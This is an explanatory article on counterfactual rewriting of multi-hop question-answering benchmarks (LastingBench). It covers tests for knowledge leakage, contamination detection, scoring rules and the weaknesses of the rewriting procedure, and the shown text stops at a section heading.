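# Counterfactual rewriting of benchmark passages to stop language models answering from memory

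## Reading tests for language models and the problem of remembered answers

Language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A reading test gives a model a passage and a question and checks its answer, but a model that remembers the answer from its training can get it right without using the passage. Counterfactual rewriting repairs such tests by editing the passage to state something plausible but false and changing the correct answer to match, so that the remembered answer is no longer correct. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four existing sets of questions, using language models to edit the passages.

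Such a set, with its correct answers and a scoring rule, is a benchmark. Researchers use benchmark scores to compare models, and developers quote them when they release a model, so it matters what a score means.

### What a benchmark item contains

Fang and colleagues write each item as a triple (C, q, a*) of context, question and correct answer. The context can be a single paragraph or a collection of documents. It contains the supporting passage, meaning the sentences that suffice to answer the question, and much of the remaining text is there to distract the model.

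Some test questions require two passages. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" One paragraph names the 7th Earl's father as John Cecil, 6th Earl, and another names the 6th Earl's father as John Cecil, 5th Earl, who is the correct answer. The reader has to find the father's name in the first paragraph, then look up that man's father in the second. Researchers call this a two-hop question (multi-hop is the general term), and they call the 6th Earl the bridge entity because he links the two paragraphs.

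### The four datasets

Three of the four question sets draw on Wikipedia. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions. Most workers saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one linking to the other, and wrote a question that needed both paragraphs. The rest wrote questions comparing two similar things, such as two bands. The workers also marked the sentences that establish the answer. The team sorted 100 of the harder questions by hand and found that about 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% had no answer in the text.

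2WikiMultihopQA, the source of the Exeter question, is much larger, with 192,606 questions, because a program generated them. Ho and colleagues filled templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and kept a question only if the Wikipedia text also contained the answer. The Exeter question comes from one of 28 logical rules (a father's father is a paternal grandfather). *ConRAG* (2026) points out that such questions give no hint of the bridge.

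*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) was designed to prevent shortcuts that older datasets allowed. It gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. To prevent this, *MuSiQue* chains single-step questions from five earlier datasets into 24,814 questions of two to four steps. It excludes any link where a trained model could answer the later step with the earlier answer masked, and any opening step that a model could answer without a text. The second filter is limited because it covered only the opening step of each chain and used Longformer, a model from 2020. A question that Longformer could not answer from memory may be easy for a model trained on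 far more of the web.

The fourth set, MultiFieldQA-en, comes from *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023). Three doctoral students wrote its 150 questions based on legal documents, government reports, encyclopedias and academic papers.

Fang and colleagues took all four sets from LongBench, a collection of 21 datasets for testing models on long inputs. For the three Wikipedia sets, Bai and colleagues sampled 200 questions each and replaced the short paragraphs with whole Wikipedia articles. They combined the articles that contain the answer with distracting ones, up to a maximum length, and shuffled them all.

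| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Original size | Items in LongBench | Average context, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers, mostly from linked pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | 112,779 | 200 | 9,151 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Templates filled from Wikidata | 192,606 | 200 | 4,887 |
| MuSiQue | Single-step questions, chained and reworded by crowd workers | 24,814 | 200 | 11,214 |
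| MultiFieldQA-en | Three doctoral students | 150 | 150 | 4,559 |

(Fang and colleagues put the average context at "5k to 60k", with no unit. The upper figure is too high for either words or tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the LongBench counts are the safer ones.)

These contexts are short compared with those in *LongBench Pro* (2026), which has inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The questions are still used, however. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) evaluates its models on all 2,417 answerable development questions in MuSiQue. The samples in LongBench are also small. With 200 items, a score near 60% has a sampling margin of roughly seven points either way, so a difference of three or four points between two models may be due to chance.

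### Exact match and token F1

Two scoring rules recur throughout this literature, and Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, give the standard definitions. Both rules ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is then identical to an accepted answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats the model's answer and the correct one as bags of tokens (here, simply words) and combines precision P, the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced:

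F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model answers the Exeter question with "5th Earl of Exeter", where the correct answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". All four of its words are in the correct answer, so P = 1. It produced four of the six correct words, so R = 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is 0, although the answer is right. If the model instead answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter", which names the wrong man, five of the six words match, so P and R are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83, higher than for the right answer. F1 is reasonable as an average over many questions but unreliable for any single one, particularly where names resemble each other.

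F1 is at least as high as exact match on every item, and therefore on average. If an answer is an exact match, the two bags hold the same words, so P, R and F1 are all 1. If it is not, it scores 0 on exact match, and F1 cannot be lower than 0. The same holds when a question has several accepted answers, because both rules take the best match. In Rajpurkar and colleagues' results, for example, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

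In *LastingBench*, Fang and colleagues report an average F1 below the average exact match for all eleven models on the unaltered HotpotQA questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Microsoft's Phi-4 has an F1 of 0.23 and an exact match of 0.63. Under the standard definitions, F1 can't be lower than exact match, so the exact-match scores must have been calculated by some other rule. The most likely one, though this is a guess, gave credit whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the output. A wordy model would then pass easily, while its extra words lowered its precision and therefore its F1. Whatever the rule was, the exact-match figures are better for comparing results within *LastingBench* than for comparing them with results from other papers.

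### What the score is meant to show

People usually quote a HotpotQA score as evidence that a model can find the relevant facts in several documents and combine them. In practice, this ability matters most for documents that were not in its training data, such as a company's contracts or the minutes of last week's meeting.

Whether the score supports the claim depends on its construct validity, the degree to which the score measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have to show that a depression questionnaire measures depression and not, say, tiredness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the term to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that gaps in validity were common.

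The main threat to reading tests is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without being shown a text. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions, passages or answers in a model's training data. Knowledge leakage is a model's ability to answer a benchmark question without its passage, whether through contamination or through general knowledge. These two terms are easily confused, but either can occur without the other. A model may retain nothing from a test question that appeared in its training data. Another may be able to identify the 5th Earl of Exeter without the passage because its training data included a history of the peerage.

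### Three ways to be right without reading

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem of remembered answers to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. There are at least three ways a language model can reach the answer "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter" without reading the passage, and they differ in how they weaken the claim that the test measures reading.

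A model may have seen the test item during training. Ho and colleagues put their dataset on the web in 2020, and a training crawl could have collected it. For LongBench, Bai and colleagues drew their samples from the test portions of the public datasets because models may well have trained on the training portions, but LongBench is also public. A score that comes from remembered answers reflects the training data and doesn't measure reading. It also makes comparisons unreliable, because a model that saw the test can outrank a better reader that didn't.

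The model may instead have seen the Wikipedia pages behind the item during training. This is not improper, since training is largely meant to teach models facts. The model may even reason through both steps, recalling the 7th Earl's father and then that man's father, without using the passage. Its score will then hold up on well-known subjects but may drop sharply on the company's contracts. Bai and colleagues suspected that models were relying on such knowledge when they did fairly well on the three Wikipedia sets without the context.

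The model may also have guessed well, in which case the score partly reflects how the questions were written. The 7th Earl's father was the 6th and his grandfather the 5th, so a model that has never heard of the family could answer by counting down. It would sometimes be wrong, since titles also pass to brothers and cousins. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" offers two answers, so a random guess is right half the time. Just over half of the questions in the full 2WikiMultihopQA compare two things in this way, so blind guessing could earn around a quarter of the marks, though the 200 questions in LongBench may have a different mix.

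Angulo and colleagues distinguish a leaked item from a known source by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a copy of the test file, but not to a Wikipedia article that was public before anyone wrote the question. They call a benchmark built on such articles "contaminated upon creation". The usual definition of contamination is awkward for these benchmarks. The passages of HotpotQA are Wikipedia text, so any model trained on Wikipedia has seen part of the benchmark, even if it has never seen a single question. Good guessing is closest to what Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, where the item is new but its template is familiar.

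They also point out that whether prior access is harmful depends on the ability being tested. A general-knowledge quiz is meant to test whether someone remembers the 5th Earl, but in a reading test, remembering him lets the test-taker answer without relying on the passage.

### The usual remedies

One response is to replace a leaked benchmark with a new one. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, takes this approach, but Fang and colleagues object that it requires collecting and checking new questions indefinitely and wastes the old benchmarks and the work put into them. New questions about old Wikipedia facts would not help much. Questions about events after a model's training work better, but only until later models train on reports of those events.

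Keeping the test private stops the item from leaking and leaves the other two routes open. Paraphrasing the questions is cheap, and may defeat a model that has memorised a string of words, but the fact stays the same and so does the answer, which means that a model that knows the fact still scores. (Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that even rephrased test items, once in the training data, raise scores a great deal.)

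Counterfactual rewriting changes the fact that a question tests. A rewritten Exeter item would give the 6th Earl a different father and make that man the correct answer. "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter" would then fail on exact match, whether the model remembered it or counted down from "6th Earl". Random guessing between two named options would still work as well as before. LastingBench, which Fang and colleagues published in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, automates the procedure for items that show signs of leakage. One language model locates the supporting passage, several false versions of it are produced, and one is chosen using a score based on how predictable the question is to a model.

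## How to tell a remembered answer from one that was read

LastingBench rewrites only the items that show signs of leakage. To find them, Fang and colleagues use three tests, each of which changes a model's input and then checks its answer. The tests don't require access to the training data, which most developers keep secret.

### The three tests

Let L(q, C) be the answer that a model gives to question q with context C, and L(q) its answer to the question alone. The correct answer is a*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes two variants of each question: q′, which should mean the same as the original, and q″, which should contradict it. As the text of the paper describes the tests, a model shows leakage on an item in any of these cases:

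- Closed-book test: L(q) = a*. The model is right without the context.
- Reworded-question test: L(q, C) = a* but L(q′, C) ≠ a*. The model is right on the original question and wrong on the rewording, as it might be if it had memorised a particular string of words.
- Contradictory-question test: L(q″, C) = a*. The model gives the original answer to a question that now asks for something else.

The table shows a selection of the results, with the models in order of release.

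| Model | Released | Closed-book: HotpotQA | Closed-book: 2WikiMultihopQA | Closed-book: MuSiQue | Original answer to contradictory question: HotpotQA | Original → reworded question: 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
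| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.83 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.83 → 0.58 |

These are exact-match scores on at most 200 questions per dataset, so each has a margin of error of up to seven points either way, and the difference between two scores has a margin of about nine. The margins may be wider for the contradictory questions, because Fang and colleagues' example command for that test stops after 100 items. If they used the same setting for the published results, a score of 0.40 has a margin of almost ten points.

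### Taking the passage away

The closed-book test is the easiest to interpret, because a model that never saw the context can't have found the answer there. Fang and colleagues take the scores as strong evidence that models memorised parts of these datasets during training. The scores do show knowledge leakage, but some of it may come from general knowledge (that Lincoln was born before Einstein, say) rather than contamination. The distinction hardly matters for repairing a benchmark, since an item that models can answer without the context is a poor test of reading either way.

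Guessing is a bigger problem, particularly on 2WikiMultihopQA. If blind guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right there, it could account for Claude 3 Haiku's whole score. GPT-4o, which scored 35%, would then have known about 13% of the answers and guessed the rest (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.35).

*Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) reports closed-book results without comparison questions. Qwen3-32B-Base scored 12% on exact match on 3,500 HotpotQA questions that depend on a bridge entity, while Fang and colleagues report 26% for Qwen3-32B on their mixed sample. Guessable comparison questions can't explain the whole gap, because MuSiQue has none and the corresponding scores there are 3% and 12%. Some of the difference probably comes from the base model's lack of training in following instructions, and some from the lenient exact-match rule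 that LastingBench appears to use.

The ranking of the datasets looks solid, at least. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, scored 29% on HotpotQA, 23% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 13% on MuSiQue, with 1,000 questions from each. *GRASP* (2026) likewise found that Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on HotpotQA without any context and much worse on MuSiQue. Fang and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue leaks less because it is newer and its questions are more tightly bound to their context. MuSiQue also filters out opening steps that a model could answer from memory, which is at least as likely a reason.

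That protection is weakening. In the *Hi-Q* experiments, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25% on MuSiQue without context, almost twice GPT-4o-mini's score. When it broke questions into parts, it often supplied bridge entities that the search had never retrieved.

A higher closed-book score in a newer or larger model doesn't mean that its developer trained it on the test. *NanoKnow* (2026) examined small models with a public training corpus and found that closed-book accuracy rose with model size. On questions from SQuAD, adding a passage multiplied the accuracy of the smallest models by 4.4 and that of the largest by 2.6, because the largest could already answer more questions without one.

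The test can also miss knowledge. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), an ordinary closed-book run suggested that nothing had leaked, but the model was allowed to decline to answer. When it had to give its best guess, it scored 0.67 on questions from HotpotQA. A familiar passage may also help a model recall an answer that it can't recall from the question alone. Conversely, a model that already knows the answer may still take it from the passage when given one. If a model answers correctly without the passage, the item can't show whether that model is reading or remembering, which is enough reason to repair it.

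### Asking the opposite

Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory HotpotQA questions, and Fang and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memorised answers. But careless reading would produce the same result, because the context hasn't changed and still contains the original answer. For example, one HotpotQA question is about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The contradictory version might be about an obscure, serious novel by the same author. A model that finds only one novel in the context may well name it, even if it has memorised nothing about Kurt Vonnegut.

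In the table, models with higher closed-book scores tend to repeat the original answers less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memory were the main cause. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have the highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA, around 40%, but give the original answer to only 18% and 13% of the contradictory questions. Qwen2.5-32B scores 27% closed-book and gives the original answer to 37% of them. The test seems to measure how closely a model reads the question at least as much as what it remembers.

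The contradictory questions are also unreliable. Fang and colleagues' published script prompts GPT-4o to rephrase each question "to have the exact opposite meaning", but many questions have no opposite. For the question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's paternal grandfather, GPT-4o might ask for the maternal grandfather, the grandson, or someone who is not his grandfather. The script doesn't check whether the correct answer has changed. For example, GPT-4o might turn "Are both directors American?" into "Are both directors non-American?" If one director is American and the other French, the answer to both questions is "no", and even a model that reads perfectly will fail the test. The same happens if "Where was she born?" becomes "Where did she die?" and the woman was born and died in Vienna.

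Fang and colleagues write that they let models respond "I don't know" because some of the altered questions have no answer. But the script for models run on their own machines doesn't include this option. Its instruction to output only the answer pushes the model towards naming something from the text.

### Asking the same thing in other words

The most striking result came from rewording, which lowered Qwen3-8B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.83 to 0.50 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.83 to 0.58, far more than chance would explain. Fang and colleagues cite these falls as evidence that newer models leak much more than their predecessors.

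Phi-4, however, rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on the same dataset, which is also too large a change to be chance. Of the nine models tested there, three did worse after the rewording, four did better and two stayed level. Memorised wording can't explain Phi-4's 17-point gain, so the rewording must have changed how hard the questions were or how the models phrased their answers. GPT-4o's versions may have been clearer, since a program had generated the originals from templates. Rewording can presumably also lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory.

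The size of Qwen3-8B's drop is also hard to explain by remembered answers. It lost 33 points after the rewording, but it could answer only 27% of the questions without the context, so even failing all of those would leave six points unexplained. The other two tests also don't show Qwen3 answering from memory more than Qwen2.5. The two 32B models have almost identical closed-book scores, and on the contradictory questions Qwen3-32B repeats the original answer less often than Qwen2.5-32B (21% against 37%).

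It is still odd that an 8B model beats GPT-4o by 11 points on the original questions but trails it by 22 when the wording changes. Training on other questions from the same templates would explain this. The model would have learned the format but would still have to read the passage for the answer. This is a form of contamination, but a counterfactual passage would do little about it because the question keeps its familiar form.

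An item can also fail this test because the rewording went wrong. If "paternal grandfather" becomes "grandfather", the mother's father is also a correct answer, but a model that names him is marked wrong. Fang and colleagues' script does not check the meaning here either. It prints the total number of correct answers before and after the rewording, but does not record which items changed. A fall of seven points on 200 questions could mean that the model lost 14 questions and gained none, or lost 50 and gained 36. The first would suggest a small, specific weakness, while the second would suggest that the answers are unstable and the rewording has little to do with the fall.

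### A rule joined by "or"

To decide which items to rewrite, Fang and colleagues ran the tests on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 (one that works through intermediate steps in writing before it answers). They revised 81% of the items in 2WikiMultihopQA, 77% in MultiFieldQA-en, 71% in HotpotQA and 61% in MuSiQue. The algorithm printed in their preprint flags an item if

L(q) = a* or L(q′, C) ≠ a* or L(q″, C) = a*

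The algorithm's middle condition omits the text's requirement that the model answer the original question correctly before it fails the reworded one. The algorithm therefore counts an item as leaked when DeepSeek-R1 can't answer it under any wording, even though there is no evidence that the model memorized the answer.

Fang and colleagues don't break the totals down by test or give DeepSeek-R1's scores, but DeepSeek-V3 can serve as a rough stand-in. On HotpotQA, it answered 71% of the original questions and 62% of the reworded ones correctly. The printed rule would flag the 38% it got wrong after rewording. The rule in the text would flag between 9% and 38%, probably near the bottom of that range, since a model tends to miss the same hard questions both times.

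MultiFieldQA-en is the most suspicious case. Few models would have memorized its legal documents and government reports. Its answers are often long, which makes an exact match unlikely even for a good reader. No model scored above 49% on the unaltered questions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 36%. If DeepSeek-R1 did about as well, and Fang and colleagues applied the rule as printed, between half and two-thirds of the dataset would count as leaked just because the detector answered wrongly, so the 77% would not be surprising. The next stage may have removed some of these items, because it searches for the supporting passage until the detector can answer correctly from it. The preprint doesn't explain what happens to an item when that search keeps failing.

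Joining the tests with "or" also increases false alarms. If a model doesn't know the answer to a yes/no question, it will guess right half the time in the closed-book test. Suppose it reads well enough to answer the reworded question correctly nine times in ten, and gives the original answer to the contradictory question one time in ten. If these events are independent, the probability that none of the three tests flags the item is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.4, so the rule wrongly flags it about 60% of the time.

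Restoring the missing condition would help most with questions that the detector can never answer, and less with those it answers only some of the time. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, point out that a single right-or-wrong mark doesn't reproduce between two evaluations of the same model, so they sample many answers to each question and estimate the probability p that the model solves it. If p is the same for both wordings, the printed rule flags an item with probability 1 − p and the rule in the text with probability p(1 − p). When p = 0, the printed rule always flags the item and the rule in the text never does. When the model solves a question 80% of the time, the two rules flag it 20% and 16% of the time, and the remedy is to ask the question several times.

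Hou and colleagues study methods that suppress memorised answers during generation, and they warn that these methods needlessly damage whatever they wrongly flag. In LastingBench, a false alarm means that a language model needlessly edits the human-written passage of a sound item and may introduce mistakes.

### One detector for every model

Leakage depends on the model as well as the item, but DeepSeek-R1's results alone determine which items are revised for all eleven models in the evaluation. Without context, GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 26%, so no single list of leaked items can suit both. An item stays unchanged if DeepSeek-R1 passes all three tests on it, even when GPT-4o can answer it from memory. GPT-5's result on MuSiQue suggests that later models will be able to answer more of the unrevised items from memory.

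Giving each model its own revised benchmark would make the scores impossible to compare. Using several models as detectors, and revising any item that at least one of them can answer closed-book, would catch more. The simplest solution is to rewrite every item and skip the detection. LastingBench already revises 61% to 81% of items, which is not far from that, and the extra work would produce a benchmark whose contents don't depend on what one model knew in early 2025.

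### Looking for traces of training

Proving contamination is harder than showing leakage, because it requires showing that a model's training data included the test itself. Some methods compare the probability a model assigns to the benchmark's text with the probability it assigns to similar text it was not trained on. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading detectors on 25 models, mostly in cases where the contents of the training data were known. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct.

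The detectors failed in different ways. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with a set that the model was definitely not trained on, and works well when the two sets are otherwise alike. When they differ in style or difficulty, it can produce a false positive. For example, it flagged parts of two benchmarks as training data for OLMo 2, although the model's published training data does not contain them. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison texts, but a benchmark is too small to train the generator well. The method got 12 of 32 verdicts right with 2,000 documents per set, and 23 of 32 when the generator was trained on nearly the full corpus.

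CoDeC, the remaining method, shows the model other examples from the same dataset and checks whether its confidence falls, which may indicate that the model already knew the material. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* and call it practical and accurate. Zarzecki and colleagues reproduced their main result, that text from the training corpus scores higher than benchmarks the model never trained on. But CoDeC gave almost the same score to the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and the part held back for testing, and an auditor usually needs to tell those two apart.

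Other comparisons are more encouraging. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* deliberately trained models on test items and found that a method based on n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) was best at identifying those items. It then used that method to produce cleaned versions of two popular benchmarks. The results are for multiple-choice questions and may not carry over to questions with long contexts and short free-form answers.

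A negative result can be misleading too. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest contaminated share of a benchmark that an audit would catch 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms:

α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items and e measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen items (the gap between their average scores, in standard deviations). With the 200 items of a LongBench dataset and e = 0.5, an audit can detect contamination only if it affects at least 35% of the items. Detecting 10% contamination would take almost 2,500 items. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found in their experiments that the formula's sample sizes were unreliable when they were small. Simulating the planned audit beforehand gave safer estimates. Still, failing to detect contamination with 200 items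 is weak evidence that a benchmark has none.

Benchmark contamination is hardest to detect in reasoning models. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on benchmark questions and then tested ten detectors on them. Almost all the detectors performed close to chance.

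## How a supporting passage is rewritten to say something else

After LastingBench flags an item, it has to find the sentences that support the original answer and change them. Fang and colleagues include the two main prompts for this in their paper.

### Finding the sentences to change

Fang and colleagues begin the search by rewording the question, hoping to make a memorised answer less likely. The Exeter question might become "Who was the father of the 7th Earl of Exeter's father?" A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 then reads the whole context and gives its answer, followed by numbered reasoning steps. After each step it has to copy the full sentence it relied on, with the original punctuation.

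Suppose the context contains these two sentences, in different articles:

- John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, was the son of John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, and Elizabeth Brownlow.
- John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was the son of John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and Anne Cavendish.

A good response names the 5th Earl and gives two steps, each with one of these sentences. LastingBench then joins the reasoning, the reworded question and the answer into one search query. An embedding model converts the query and each chunk of the context into vectors, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. LastingBench keeps the few chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

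The question alone would often make a poor query because it doesn't contain the name of the bridge entity. For example, the HotpotQA question about the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* doesn't include Kurt Vonnegut's name. The model's reasoning includes it, so adding that reasoning to the query helps the search find the sentence about Vonnegut's novel.

The search function in Fang and colleagues' code, *LastingBench / utils /util.py* on Hugging Face, treats each sentence as a chunk and keeps three by default. That is enough for the Exeter question, but some MuSiQue questions have four steps, and three sentences can't cover four facts unless one of them states two. The function also ranks each sentence separately, so three sentences about the 7th Earl's parents could take all three places and leave out the one about his grandfather. A sentence that begins "He was the son of" is also hard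 to use on its own, because it doesn't show who "he" is.

### A check that memory can pass

Fang and colleagues check that the search has found enough by giving the same model the reworded question and only the retrieved sentences. If the model doesn't produce the original answer, LastingBench updates the query and searches again.

This check is weaker when DeepSeek-R1 may already know the answer. An item can be flagged because DeepSeek-R1 answered it with no context, and a model that can do that can also answer it when given three irrelevant sentences. Suppose the search returns the sentence about the 7th Earl's parents and two about Burghley House, the family home. A reader who knows nothing about the family couldn't name the grandfather from these, but DeepSeek-R1 might name him from memory, and the sentences would pass. The check is therefore less informative about items the model can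 answer from memory, which most need repair, than about items it failed closed-book.

The first step has the same weakness. Fang and colleagues treat a correct answer as a sign that the model's reasoning captured the key clues, but a model that has memorized the answer can produce reasoning to fit it. Rewording the question does little to prevent this.

If the sentences that pass don't contain the fact to be changed, the rewriting is likely to go wrong. The rewriting model will probably add a false grandfather to one of them, while the true sentence about the 6th Earl's father remains elsewhere in the context.

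One solution is to run the check with a model that can't answer the question without the passage. A simpler one is to test the sentences after rewriting them. No model should remember the replacement answer, so if a model can give it from the rewritten sentences alone, they very probably contain what a reader needs. Yes/no questions are an exception, since a model can guess the answer. Testing the rewritten sentences would take one more model call per item, but Fang and colleagues don't report doing it.

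### Writing the false version

The second prompt gives the model the role of "a creative contrarian", along with the question, the original answer and the retrieved sentences. The model first proposes a short alternative answer that is "plausible but intentionally misleading". It then rewrites the sentences to support that answer, changing only what is necessary and leaving enough information to answer the question.

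For the Exeter item, the model might invent a man called Edmund Cecil of Stamford:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? | Unchanged |
| Sentence about the 7th Earl | John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, was the son of John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, and Elizabeth Brownlow. | Unchanged |
| Sentence about the 6th Earl | John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was the son of John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and Anne Cavendish. | John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was the son of Edmund Cecil of Stamford and Anne Cavendish. |
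| Correct answer | John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | Edmund Cecil of Stamford |

The question still takes two steps to answer. Each version LastingBench generates has its own replacement answer, so choosing a version by conditional perplexity also determines the new correct answer.

The new sentences then have to go back into the context. A function in the Hugging Face helper file replaces every exact match of a piece of text, ignoring capitalization. If it finds no match, it returns the context unchanged without warning, which is probably why the first prompt strictly requires sentences to be copied exactly. Another function can correct a slight misquotation by finding the sentence that best matches its words. It always returns its best match, however poor, so it would return a sentence even for a quotation the model had made up.

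Finally, Hugging Face's *LastingBench/utils/convert.py* script finds each rewritten question in the original dataset and overwrites its context and accepted answers. It doesn't check whether the new context contains the replacement answer or still contains the original one.

### What a sound rewrite requires

The repaired item is a fair test of reading only if the new context supports the replacement answer and no longer supports the original. The context should leave only one correct answer, which takes as many steps to reach as before, and the altered facts should fit with everything else in it. The prompt includes only the requirement that the sentences support the new answer.

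Even a rewrite meant to support the new answer can fail if the model edits the wrong sentence. For example, the model might make Edmund Cecil the father of the 7th Earl and also enter Edmund as the correct answer. A careful reader will then look for Edmund's own father and find nothing. The same problem arises if the model writes that Edmund "brought up" the 6th Earl, since that makes him a guardian but not necessarily a parent.

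Removing support for the original answer is harder, because long contexts repeat the same facts. For example, another article in the context, about the 5th Earl, might say that "his eldest son, John, succeeded him as 6th Earl". If LastingBench's search didn't retrieve this sentence, it would stay unchanged, and the context would give the 6th Earl two fathers. A model that found both statements and chose the 5th Earl would be marked wrong, even if it had read more of the context than a model that stopped after finding Edmund. The rewriting model can't prevent this because it sees only the retrieved sentences. Searching the finished context for the original answer would find many of the remaining mentions, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether they reveal the relationship.

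A rewrite can also create a second correct answer. To make the change look natural, a model might describe the 6th Earl as "the son of Edmund Cecil of Stamford and the adopted son of John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". Either man could then count as the paternal grandfather. A milder version of the problem arises because the rewriting model supplies only one phrase for the answer key. If that phrase is "Edmund Cecil of Stamford", standard exact match marks "Edmund Cecil" wrong.

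A rewrite can easily change the number of steps by accident. To make sure the sentences are sufficient, the model might write that the 7th Earl was "the son of the 6th Earl and the grandson of Edmund Cecil of Stamford". This sentence alone answers the question, so a reader no longer has to combine two passages. Trivedi and colleagues filtered shortcuts out of the original MuSiQue items, but a rewrite can introduce new ones.

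With comparison questions, a small change to one sentence can make another impossible. For "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?", the only sensible replacement answer is Einstein. The model could move Lincoln's birth from 1809 to 1889, but another sentence may say that he became president in 1861. A reader who notices has good reason to treat 1889 as a misprint and answer "Lincoln". Moving Einstein's birth to 1779 instead creates a similar problem, because he would then have been 126 when he published the theory of relativity.

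The Exeter rewrite in the table has a similar flaw. If the article on the 6th Earl says that he succeeded his father in 1700, his father must have been an earl, which Edmund Cecil of Stamford apparently wasn't. To fix this, the model would also have to change the line of succession and perhaps the numbering of the earls. Asking for minimal edits keeps the item close to the original but makes such contradictions more likely. Rules can catch some of them in benchmarks built from templates, but this is much harder with ordinary Wikipedia prose.

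### From Dubai to Mars

Fang and colleagues change "Dubai" to "Mars" in the diagram that illustrates their method. This is a bad rewrite by the standard of their own prompt. Doha or Muscat would be plausible, since a reader who didn't know the real answer might accept either. Mars isn't a city, and it would clash with almost any other detail about the place in the context, such as its airport or ruling family.

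The example may only be there to make the change obvious in a diagram. One advantage is that hardly any model would remember or guess "Mars", so a model that gives this answer almost certainly took it from the text. But a word so out of place may be easy to find without following the steps of the question. A good reader might also reject it as an error, and the item would then partly test whether a model will repeat an absurd statement.

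A plausible replacement answer can still be impossible. David Cecil, 3rd Earl of Exeter, died in 1643, about thirty years before the 6th Earl was born, so he can't be the answer, though he seems a better replacement than an invented Edmund because he was a real member of the family and held the right title. A context made of whole articles could easily include the dates of his death and the 6th Earl's birth. The rewriting model can't check the context for these dates, although it may have learned them in training.

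Fang and colleagues don't report that anyone read the rewritten items or tested whether they could still be answered. The shares of revised items they give imply about 540 rewrites across the four datasets. Without a check on at least a sample, readers can't know how many are defective. This matters because a defective item can lower a model's score just as a successful rewrite does.

### Replacing words by hand

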